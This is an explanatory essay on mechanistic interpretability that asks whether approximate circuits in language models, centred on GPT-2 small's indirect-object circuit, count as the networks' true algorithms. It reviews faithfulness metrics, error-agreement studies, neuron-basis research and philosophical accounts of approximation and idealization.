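# Whether an approximate circuit can be a neural network's true algorithm

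## What circuits are and what they leave unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, by examining their internal parts and intervening on them. Much of the work goes into finding circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually also propose an algorithm, a short series of steps in ordinary language that the network supposedly carries out. In *Zoom In* (2020), an early statement of the programme, Chris Olah and colleagues claimed that studying the connections between neurons reveals "meaningful algorithms in the weights of neural networks".

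A circuit run on its own usually only approximates the network's outputs, leaving some of the network's behavior unexplained. This raises the question of whether the algorithm attributed to the circuit is the one the network actually runs or only a useful summary. The question is partly about neural networks and partly an older philosophical one about what it takes for any physical system to run an algorithm.

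### Transformers, circuits and ablation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. For a language model, the task is predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might put its highest probability on "be". The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, which are the numbers the units compute, change from one input to the next.

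Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a running total at each token's position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the total, computes something and adds the result back in. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. The heads move information between positions. One set of weights in a head determines how strongly it attends to each token, by comparing a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at each position it can draw on. Another set determines what information the head copies. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs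 add up, so it makes sense to ask what the network would do without any one of them. At the end, the network converts the total at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

The network forms a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs or single neurons and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a subgraph. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing each outside component's activity with a value that carries no information about the current input, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Later parts of the network may rely on a component's usual level of activity as a sort of constant, which is lost if the activity is set to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used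 the component's average over a set of reference sentences instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses this "mean ablation", on circuits built from individual neurons, and scores the circuits with a ratio.

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

Each term in the ratio is an average over many inputs, and the "empty circuit" is the network with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. Because the ratio uses averages, a circuit can score close to 1 while overshooting on some inputs and undershooting on others.

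### Algorithm and implementation

The distinction between a circuit and the algorithm attributed to it has a precedent in cognitive science. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels: the problem it solves (computational), the representations and steps it uses to solve it (algorithmic), and the physical parts that carry out those steps (implementation). A cash register, for example, solves the problem of addition. It may add digits from right to left and carry, using either gears or transistors. A child with a pencil can use the same algorithm without sharing any parts with the machine. Two machines can also produce identical totals with different algorithms, so correct outputs alone are not enough to determine which algorithm a machine uses.

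Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models and put circuits at the implementation level. They add that neural networks blur the line between implementation and algorithm, which is fair, since nobody writes down the algorithm before training. The distinction is still useful here because the circuit may fail to reproduce the network, and the interpretation (the human-readable algorithm) may separately fail to describe the circuit. Faithfulness scores measure only how well the circuit reproduces the network, so a circuit with a perfect score of 1 could still be matched with the wrong algorithm.

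### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models when Wang and colleagues analysed it in 2022. To their knowledge, their study was the largest attempt yet to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model from end to end.

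The behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They then gave an algorithm that suffices for the task:

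1. Identify all the previous names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that their circuit implements this. They found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. For one head at a time, they replaced what it sent along a chosen route with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped sharply, the route mattered. The resulting account is easier to follow forwards, from input to output.

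It begins at the second "John". Heads there that the researchers call Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and write down that a repetition has occurred, and where. A second route delivers the same message. Previous Token Heads copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it, "went", and Induction Heads at the second "John" attend to "went" and pick that information up. (Induction heads were already familiar from the work of Elhage and colleagues, where they continue repeated sequences. In this circuit their output serves as a pointer, and Wang and colleagues did not establish how.)

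The suppression happens at the final word, "to". Four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence) attend mainly to the second "John" and pick up the information that the name is repeated. They write this information into the queries of a later group, the Name Mover Heads, which reduces those heads' attention to "John". The three Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" among the earlier names, and copy whatever they attend to into the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues computed what these heads would write if they attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

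The S-Inhibition Heads suppress "John" through two signals, one that amounts to "avoid the name John" and one that amounts to "avoid this place in the sentence". Wang and colleagues reversed each signal separately by swapping in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name signal cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the place signal took it to −0.99, so that the model now favoured "John", and reversing both took it to −3.16. A simple sum of the two effects, 2.31 for place and 0.99 for name, fits the results with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference. This is strong causal evidence that the heads do roughly the job attributed to them, although it doesn't quite match the algorithm, whose second step removes names, while the network mostly marks a position.

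The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Each head belongs to the circuit only at a particular word in the sentence, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all head-position pairs. With every other head mean-ablated, the circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's 3.56. That 13% shortfall is why the circuit is usually quoted as achieving 87% of the model's performance.

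The account leaves out more than the missing 13%. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running in the circuit, and when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Two of the circuit's 26 heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads, make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty when the model is wrong, but none of the three steps accounts for it. The researchers also expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads make up almost a third of the circuit.

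This redundancy is a reason not to rely on faithfulness alone, since a circuit can match the intact model yet omit components that matter when others fail. So Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same set of heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing the two again. The results stayed close when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal made the circuit and model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

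The algorithm does not fully explain the model's behavior on sentences outside the templates. Wang and colleagues tried passages in which both names repeat. In one, John and Mary go to the store, a short extra sentence says that Mary had a good day, and then John hands over the milk. Taken literally, the three steps would remove both names and leave nothing to output. The model did get worse, as duplicate detection predicts, and chose the wrong name 23% of the time. But the algorithm cannot explain why the model still preferred the right name the other 77% of the time. Even on the ordinary task, the circuit matches the model less closely than the headline figure suggests. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that under mean ablation the circuit reproduces only 15.2% of the model's mistakes.

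### Three claims that cannot all be true

Even so, the heads identified in GPT-2 small exist, and interfering with them changes the output in the ways Wang and colleagues describe. The difficulty is with the word "implements". Each of the following three claims is plausible, but they cannot all be true.

- Exactness: a system runs an algorithm only if it matches the algorithm exactly.
- Partial match: circuits, and the algorithms attached to them, match the network only in part.
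- Realism: some networks really run the algorithms that circuit research attributes to them.

The requirement of exactness comes from how philosophers and computer scientists usually define implementation. David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, state for state and transition for transition. This definition does not allow approximate matches. It is a philosophical proposal, not a theorem, because the mathematical theory of computation does not cover the relation between abstract computations and the physical systems that run them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out.

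The results just described are evidence that circuits match the network only partially. The method almost guarantees some loss, because researchers want circuits much smaller than the network, and the parts they remove usually contributed something to its behavior.

Realism is close to being the field's working assumption. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest that one way to think about networks is that they learn parameters which "implement neural algorithms". Their most persuasive case is a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. Because no one had designed or expected the algorithm, finding it looks like a discovery about the network. *A Mathematical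 Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar commitment by defining the field so that its explanations must be "ontic". It distinguishes these from explanations that aim to make a system understandable or predictable, which may use idealizations with no direct counterpart in reality.

If we give up the requirement of exactness, a network can run an algorithm and still depart from it, so we have to specify how far it may depart and by what measure. The choice of measure matters because the same circuit accounts for 87% of the average logit difference but 15% of the mistakes. With too much tolerance, a single network will count as running several algorithms that contradict one another.

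Giving up partial match means betting that the mismatch is a limitation of today's circuits and that a finished account would fit exactly. Wang and colleagues knowingly left some parts unanalysed, which gives this bet some support. But a finished account may keep growing until it includes the whole network. A circuit that contains every head and every MLP has a faithfulness of 1 and explains nothing. An exact fit is also possible if we keep the short algorithm and add a list of the cases where the network departs from it, but how much this explains depends on how long the list gets.

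Without realism, the three steps for finding "Mary" are a useful story about GPT-2 small, not an algorithm the network carries out. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) move partly toward this view in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They deny that a network has one true decomposition, and they would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their position still allows that networks run algorithms, since one network might support several good descriptions at different levels. Someone who rejected realism entirely could accept every experimental result, but would have a weaker case for relying on the algorithm beyond the experiments. If the network really removes repeated names, we have reason to expect it to do so in sentences no one has tried. The algorithm's success on the 15 tested templates is much weaker evidence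 about the next one if it only summarizes the sentences people did try.

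## How large the unexplained part is and whether it has structure

When a circuit matches a network only in part, both the size of the mismatch and whether it has a systematic cause matter. If the deviations were small and had no pattern, the proposed algorithm could still be a good account of what the network does. The algorithm would be missing a step, however, if the deviations had causes of their own that pushed the network towards particular answers.

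A trained network with fixed weights gives the same logits for the same input every time, so the part of its behavior that a circuit leaves unexplained is not random in the usual sense. Calling that part "noise" can only mean that it follows no pattern worth describing, which researchers can test.

### Where the error comes from

The most obvious source of error is omission: whatever the ablated components contributed is lost.

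Another source of unexplained activity appears when researchers describe a network in units other than its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder uses such features to predict the output of a whole MLP from its input. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The rewriting is never exact, so the real activation is the sum of the features plus an error vector. This error can be larger than the usual statistic, the share of variance explained, suggests. If the features account for 90% of the variance in the activations, the error vector is still typically about a third as long as the activation, because variance goes with the square of length and the square root of 0.1 is 0.32.

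Researchers also measure reconstruction error by putting the reconstructed activity back into the network and checking how much worse it predicts text. They often report the result as a share of the damage done by deleting the layer, which can make the reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose the network's loss (its average prediction error) is 3, deleting the layer raises it to 10, and the reconstruction raises it to 3.35. The reconstruction then recovers 95% of the lost performance, although a rise of 0.35 would be a serious drop in performance for a language model.

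Attribution graphs include this error explicitly. An attribution graph maps, for a single prompt, how the active features influence one another and the output. Wherever the features don't fully reconstruct the network's activity, the graph adds an error node containing the difference. With these nodes included, the graph's sums agree with the real network on that prompt. But error nodes have only outgoing connections, and the graph doesn't show what the missing activity represents or how the network computed it. A graph can therefore match the network exactly on a prompt even when much of the influence on the output comes from nodes that nobody can interpret.

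Error can also come from describing a circuit imprecisely. For example, the algorithm for identifying indirect objects is described as removing names, but the heads mostly mark a position. Faithfulness scores don't measure this kind of error.

Finally, averaging over inputs adds no error of its own but can conceal a good deal of it, especially when the failures are rare.

### What a faithfulness score measures

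The faithfulness ratio F is 0 for the fully ablated network and 1 for the full network, but it can exceed 1. Some components, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads, work against the right answer, so a circuit that omits them can score higher than the full network. If the full network scores 3, the fully ablated network scores 0, and the omitted components lowered the score by 1, then the circuit scores 4 and F is about 1.33. A value above 1 is a mismatch, as is a value below 1, although it can look like a success in a list of results.

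F also depends on the ablation method. Zhang and colleagues scored the original 26-head circuit in three ways. F was 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with activity taken from a different sentence containing three different names (resampling), and 0.906 with constants trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's (optimal ablation). The unexplained part of the same circuit is therefore 4%, 36% or 9%, depending on the method. None of these is the true figure, because each method tests whether the circuit can do without something different.

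### Whether circuits make the same mistakes

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a circuit makes errors on the same inputs as the network. They generated 100,000 test sentences for the indirect object task and compared only the logits of the two names in each sentence. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of them. A circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time but reproduce none of its errors. The researchers therefore scored agreement separately on the 884 errors and on a sample of 10,000 correct answers.

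Zhang and colleagues tested the manual circuit alongside circuits from three automated methods, which select connections ("edges") between components. ACDC removes edges one at a time and makes a removal permanent if the output hardly changes. EAP-IG estimates the importance of every edge from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Edge Pruning trains a gate on each edge and keeps the edges whose gates end up open. They set all three methods to match the model's full output distribution, so none was designed to favor correct answers.

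| Circuit | Ablation | F | Correct answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (26 heads) | mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Manual (26 heads) | resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC (402 edges) | mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| ACDC (402 edges) | resampling | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | resampling | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
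| Edge Pruning (about 260 edges) | mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Edge Pruning (about 260 edges) | resampling | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuits match 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Choosing between the two names at random would match about half of the errors. The last row is the biggest problem for relying on F, because the circuit's score of 1.002 is almost perfect, yet it misses more than four in five errors. EAP-IG does best, but it needs about sixteen times as many edges as ACDC.

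Errors made up only 135 of the 13,000 sentences used to find the circuits for the indirect object task, which may be part of why the circuits matched errors poorly. But Zhang and colleagues also found that a circuit matched errors less often than correct answers on a task where errors are common. Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, answered 430 of the 1,119 multiple-choice science questions used for discovery incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of its correct answers on test questions but only 54.4% of its errors. When the researchers gave errors half of the total weight during an ACDC search on the indirect object task, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

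A better objection is that the model's errors tend to have small margins. If the model favours the wrong name only slightly, any small disturbance will flip the choice, so the circuit's failure to reproduce the error is weak evidence against the circuit. Zhang and colleagues were able to pair 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers that the model had given by nearly the same margin, within 0.1 of a logit. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit matched 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Pairing reduced the gap from 84 percentage points to 80, so small margins explain very little of it. Under resampling they explain more, since the gap fell from 50.5 points to 31.3.

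The objection is better supported on other tasks. A circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers to the harder science questions. It reproduced 46.7% of the correct answers whose margins were as thin as those of the errors, and 54.9% of the errors themselves. In that setting, the circuit does poorly when margins are thin, whether or not the model's answer is correct. Gemma's circuits for the easier science questions, however, still showed gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching for margin at three of the sizes tested.

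The gap between how often a circuit reproduces the model's correct answers and how often it reproduces its errors also closes on a task called Docstring, in which a four-layer transformer has to name the next argument when documenting a Python function. The model chooses among 14 possible answers and is wrong about 35% of the time. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. The gap for the manual Docstring circuit also nearly vanished under resampling, but only because its agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. A small gap is therefore encouraging only if both rates are high, and even the EAP-IG circuit failed to reproduce about a third of the answers of each kind.

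### What the missing heads were doing

These results show that circuits fail to reproduce errors the model makes, but not whether those errors have anything in common. Zhang and colleagues investigated this in the manual circuit by searching through 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one position in the sentence. The search rewarded additions that restored the model's errors, and penalised extra size and lost agreement on correct answers. It selected 63 additions.

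The researchers then made no further changes to the enlarged circuit and ran it on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of those errors and the enlarged one 75.1%. Agreement on the model's correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Because errors are so rare, this small drop meant 106 fewer matches on correct answers, compared with 137 more on errors. On a further 5,200 sentences the drop was 0.85 points, more than the half point the researchers had been willing to tolerate.

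Two controls make it unlikely that just any enlargement would have done as well. Random additions with the same structure brought error agreement to between 17% and 41%. The researchers also biased the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, by enough to lose the same number of correct answers. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, so the restored heads carry information about which sentences the model will get wrong.

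Part of that information concerns the object being given. In one test sentence, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to somebody. The answer should be "Sara", but GPT-2 small predicts "Courtney". In the enlarged circuit, the restored heads bring in information about the object, which changes how the S-Inhibition Heads process the signal that "Courtney" is a repeat. The Name Mover Heads then pay more attention to "Courtney" and copy it. Zhang and colleagues transplanted only the altered inhibition signal into the original circuit, and it predicted the wrong name in 120 of the 137 recovered cases. When they replaced the information about the object with information about a "snack" and left everything else in place, the circuit gave the right answer in 107 cases. Holding the inhibition signal fixed during the swap undid 68 of those corrections. They did not find out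 which property of the bone causes this effect.

A smaller share of the errors starts earlier, in the first layer, where five heads alter how the network represents the correct name. This makes it harder for the Name Mover Heads to find that name later. Transplanting this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

The remainder for this circuit has structure. Much of it passes through the same heads that produce the right answers. The three-step algorithm's rule, "remove every repeated name", describes what usually happens, but how strongly the network removes a name depends partly on the object changing hands, which the algorithm leaves out. Including this dependence makes the circuit more than three times as large, and the larger circuit still misses a quarter of the errors. The improvement concerns less than 1% of sentences. Ignoring the dependence makes little difference when predicting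 the average logit difference, but it leaves out the whole explanation of why the model said "Courtney".

The remainder can also have a more mundane structure. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small language model, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed bonus or penalty to each possible answer on the harder science questions. Error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on correct answers from 59.3% to 70.3%. A good part of what the circuit lacked was therefore a constant bias towards some answer labels. This is a real regularity in how the circuit differs from the model, but hardly a missing step of reasoning.

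### Error that the test creates

Some of the residual error may come from the way researchers run the test rather than from something the circuit lacks. When they replace the activity outside a circuit, the components inside receive inputs they would never get in the intact network, so they compute different values. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues call this context distortion and ask whether it can give the worse of two circuits the better faithfulness score.

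They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the network. The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on one set of prompts. They checked this score against how often the circuit gave the model's answer on a separate set, even when that answer was wrong. For one task, completing a span of years, they accepted any sensible answer instead. They counted a misranking when the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

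Under resampling, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits that automated methods found in pretrained language models, depending on the method. Misranking can happen without a flawed search, since the score also misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs when the researchers made their own variants of published circuits by swapping components in and out. Other forms of ablation did worse. On an acronym-completion task, setting the missing activity to zero led to misranking in 33.8% of pairs, and in those pairs the favoured circuit matched the model's answers 25 percentage points less often than the other circuit, on average.

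Most of the losses under resampling are small. Among the hand-made variants, the median misranking lost one percentage point, and 333 of 2,879 lost five points or more. A score based on probabilities and a count of matching answers will also sometimes differ without either being faulty, because a tiny shift in probability can change a close answer while a large shift elsewhere changes nothing. The measure used to judge the rankings also runs each circuit with resampled activity around it, so it doesn't show how the components behave in the undisturbed network either.

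To test whether distortion caused the misrankings, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals without changing the circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that made the score higher for the better circuit, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. This result is weaker than it looks, because they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and some attempts restored most of what the ablation had removed. The better evidence is that in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically 17 individual connections, was enough.

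Such a result makes it harder to say what belongs to the mechanism. The restored signals might carry information that the task needs, which would mean the circuit was incomplete. Or they might only keep the retained components in their normal working range, much as a radio needs a steady voltage that carries none of the broadcast. Ablating either kind of signal produces residual error, but only missing task information would be a gap in the algorithm.

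### Single inputs, changing samples and guarantees

Scoring each input separately can reveal failures that an average hides, but using a ratio as the score causes its own problems. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) divided the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect for each input, and defined unfaithfulness as the ratio's distance from 1. On one sentence testing subject-verb agreement, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but adding more edges raised it to around 80.

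The extreme scores came mostly from dividing by a full-model effect close to zero, rather than from a large failure of the circuit. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20 although the two differ by only 0.2. When Wu and colleagues measured the plain difference instead, the pattern reversed, and the inputs with the smallest effects tended to have the smallest gaps. The error-agreement figures don't have this problem because they count choices and don't divide by a quantity that can be close to zero. The extreme scores on single inputs and the missing errors are therefore separate findings, and only the missing errors are much evidence about the mechanism.

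Circuits also change with the examples used to find them. Wu and colleagues traced part of this instability to the way EAP-IG scores an edge. EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from one sentence to another, averages the output's sensitivity to the edge over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the edge's activity. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the sensitivity at each step by the change in activity at that step and adds up the results. Circuits found by CEAP on different samples of the same data overlapped at least as much as those found by EAP-IG, and often more. Rewording the prompts was a harder problem, because the model tended to use different circuits for different sentence templates, even on the same task. A circuit found by averaging over templates may therefore omit parts that are essential to one of them.

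In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) deal with unstable samples by running a discovery method many times on random subsets of the examples. They keep a component if nearly all the runs include it, exclude it if nearly all omit it, and otherwise leave it undecided. They prove, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, that these decisions would not change if a limited number of examples were added, removed or replaced. The resulting circuits were smaller and usually more accurate. But the guarantee covers only stability, so a stable circuit could still leave out the same important component every time.

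A guarantee of faithfulness itself is possible for small networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The proof covers every point in a continuous region around the chosen inputs, including all the points that no one has tested. They compared this with the usual practice of checking a sample of inputs, on four sets of images:

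| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

The circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by proof are guaranteed to hold throughout a small neighbourhood of a particular image, and they needed only one to three extra components on average. So some ordinary circuits fail because they weren't checked thoroughly enough, and a slightly larger circuit fixes the problem. The method takes about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10, compared with under a second for sampling, and verification software cannot yet handle anything like a modern language model. The proven circuits are also still approximations. Their outputs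 must stay within a tolerance, which puts a strict upper bound on the error in each neighbourhood, unlike an average, but the error may not be zero.

### Sparse networks and single neurons

The error may be large because ordinary networks are tangled, in which case it would shrink in a network built to be legible. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers on computer code with most of the weights forced to be zero, which made the circuits for particular tasks smaller. Smaller circuits are easier to read, but we can't tell from their size alone how much of the behaviour they miss.

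Wu and colleagues used two coding tasks to test whether sparsity had pushed these models into using one circuit per task. The tasks were closing a quotation with the right kind of mark and choosing between "else" and "elif". The models still used different circuits for different templates of the same task. These circuits overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did the circuits for entirely different tasks, and by a comparable amount for the quotation task. The extra overlap may only mean that a model with few connections has to reuse them for unrelated purposes. Sparse training makes circuits more compact, but this evidence doesn't settle whether any one of them covers its task.

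Another option is to keep ordinary networks and describe them in terms of their own neurons. This removes reconstruction error, because a neuron's activation is a number the network itself computes. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that they gave up too soon and that most neurons in today's models are already understandable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis.

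The next month, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). This model sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, known as experts. For every token, the researchers kept the most strongly active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. That omission error is small, but it is open to the same doubt as F, because an average over ordinary text could hide large losses on rare inputs.

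How small the kept share of neurons is also depends on how it is counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model has a further expert that always runs, which the Goodfire team left untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. This is a first post by a little-known group, but the trend held in all four families of conventional models it covered. A description with 286,000 active parts per token is sparse in proportion but far too large for anyone to read. Circuits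 for a single task can be much smaller, since they only need to account for one behaviour.

Describing a network's own neurons involves no reconstruction error, so the error of interpretation is easier to measure. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. They then ablated the neuron and had a model simulate its activity from the description alone, token by token, in passages where the neuron fires strongly. The simulated activity repaired 73% of the damage that any such simulation could have repaired. The descriptions therefore miss roughly a quarter of what a neuron contributes when it fires strongly. They are probably worse for weak activity, since the team found that the strongest firings were also the easiest to describe. The 73% figure also doesn't measure how the errors combine when an explanation relies on dozens of descriptions.

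Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, address the same question by looking mainly at what a neuron adds to the model's prediction rather than at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the Gospels and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and in both cases it adds the name "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This makes it more plausible that a label for a neuron can be accurate, though it does not measure how much of a behaviour a small set of labelled neurons would reproduce. Their work on facts suggests that a small set will often be insufficient. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented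 something related to the fact, so a small circuit for it would leave out interpretable neurons that contribute to the answer.

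## Approximation, abstraction and idealization

An algorithm that misses part of what a network does is an inaccurate description of it, but scientists routinely use inaccurate descriptions, often for good reasons. Philosophers of science distinguish several ways a description can depart from the truth. These distinctions help to identify which claims about a circuit its residual error is evidence against.

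### A falling body

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealizations, which scientists often conflate. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied, which he calls the target. An idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the target.

His example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. The medium slows it in proportion to its speed, so that after t seconds it is moving at

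v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and k measures the drag. If k is 0.1 per second, the body is moving at 9.33 m/s after one second. The first term alone, v = gt, gives 9.8 m/s, which is about 5% too fast. As a statement about this body, v = gt is an approximation. The same formula is exactly true of a body falling in a vacuum, and anyone who explains the real fall by describing the vacuum case is using an idealization. The number is 9.8 either way. But nothing in the description of the vacuum is false, and the error only comes in when someone carries the result back to the real body.

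We can always turn an idealization into an approximation by keeping the formula and dropping the imagined system it describes, such as a vacuum, but we can't always turn an approximation into an idealization. Norton imagines stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But the ellipsoids approach the shape of an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. So 2.36 is a good approximation for long ellipsoids, but it is not a property of the cylinder. A formula can therefore be accurate without exactly describing a simpler system.

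How well a substitute works also depends on what we want to know. In another of Norton's examples, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how the block stacks, but not how it floats.

Unlike approximation and idealization, abstraction leaves details out without misdescribing what remains. For example, "The body speeds up as it falls" omits drag without implying that there is none. The map of the London Underground, which Sullivan (2024) discusses in *SIDEs*, combines abstraction with distortion by leaving out most of what lies between stations and drawing winding tunnels as straight lines.

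### Reasons to keep a false description

Many philosophers use "idealization" more broadly than Norton, for any deliberate distortion. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) does so, and sorts idealizations by the reasons for making them. A Galilean idealization makes a problem tractable, and scientists expect to remove it as their methods improve. A minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon, with no plan to add the rest. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models of one thing because each is useful for something.

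The reason for idealizing affects how we should interpret the leftover error. In a Galilean model, later work should reduce the error, whereas in a minimalist model the error should already be trivial. If it isn't, the model has failed as a minimalist model.

Michael Strevens is the main defender of the minimalist view, and the ideal gas law is its usual example. The law assumes that gas particles never interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Physicists can check this by writing a more accurate equation as the ideal gas law plus a series of corrections, which are tiny under those conditions. On Strevens's account, the false assumption therefore correctly indicates that interactions make no difference here. Strevens (2020) gives the general rule that a causal model should correctly describe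 whatever makes a difference to its target phenomenon, though he adds that "making a difference" can be understood in several ways.

In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik argues that idealizations can help us understand because they are false. Biologists who use game theory to explain cooperation assume that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success, which ignores how organisms inherit traits. Adding the genetics would make the explanation more accurate for one species, but it would hide a pattern found in both bacteria and governments. Catherine Elgin similarly calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) disagree in *Idealizations and Understanding*, arguing that falsehoods as such, however convenient, add nothing of epistemic value to understanding.

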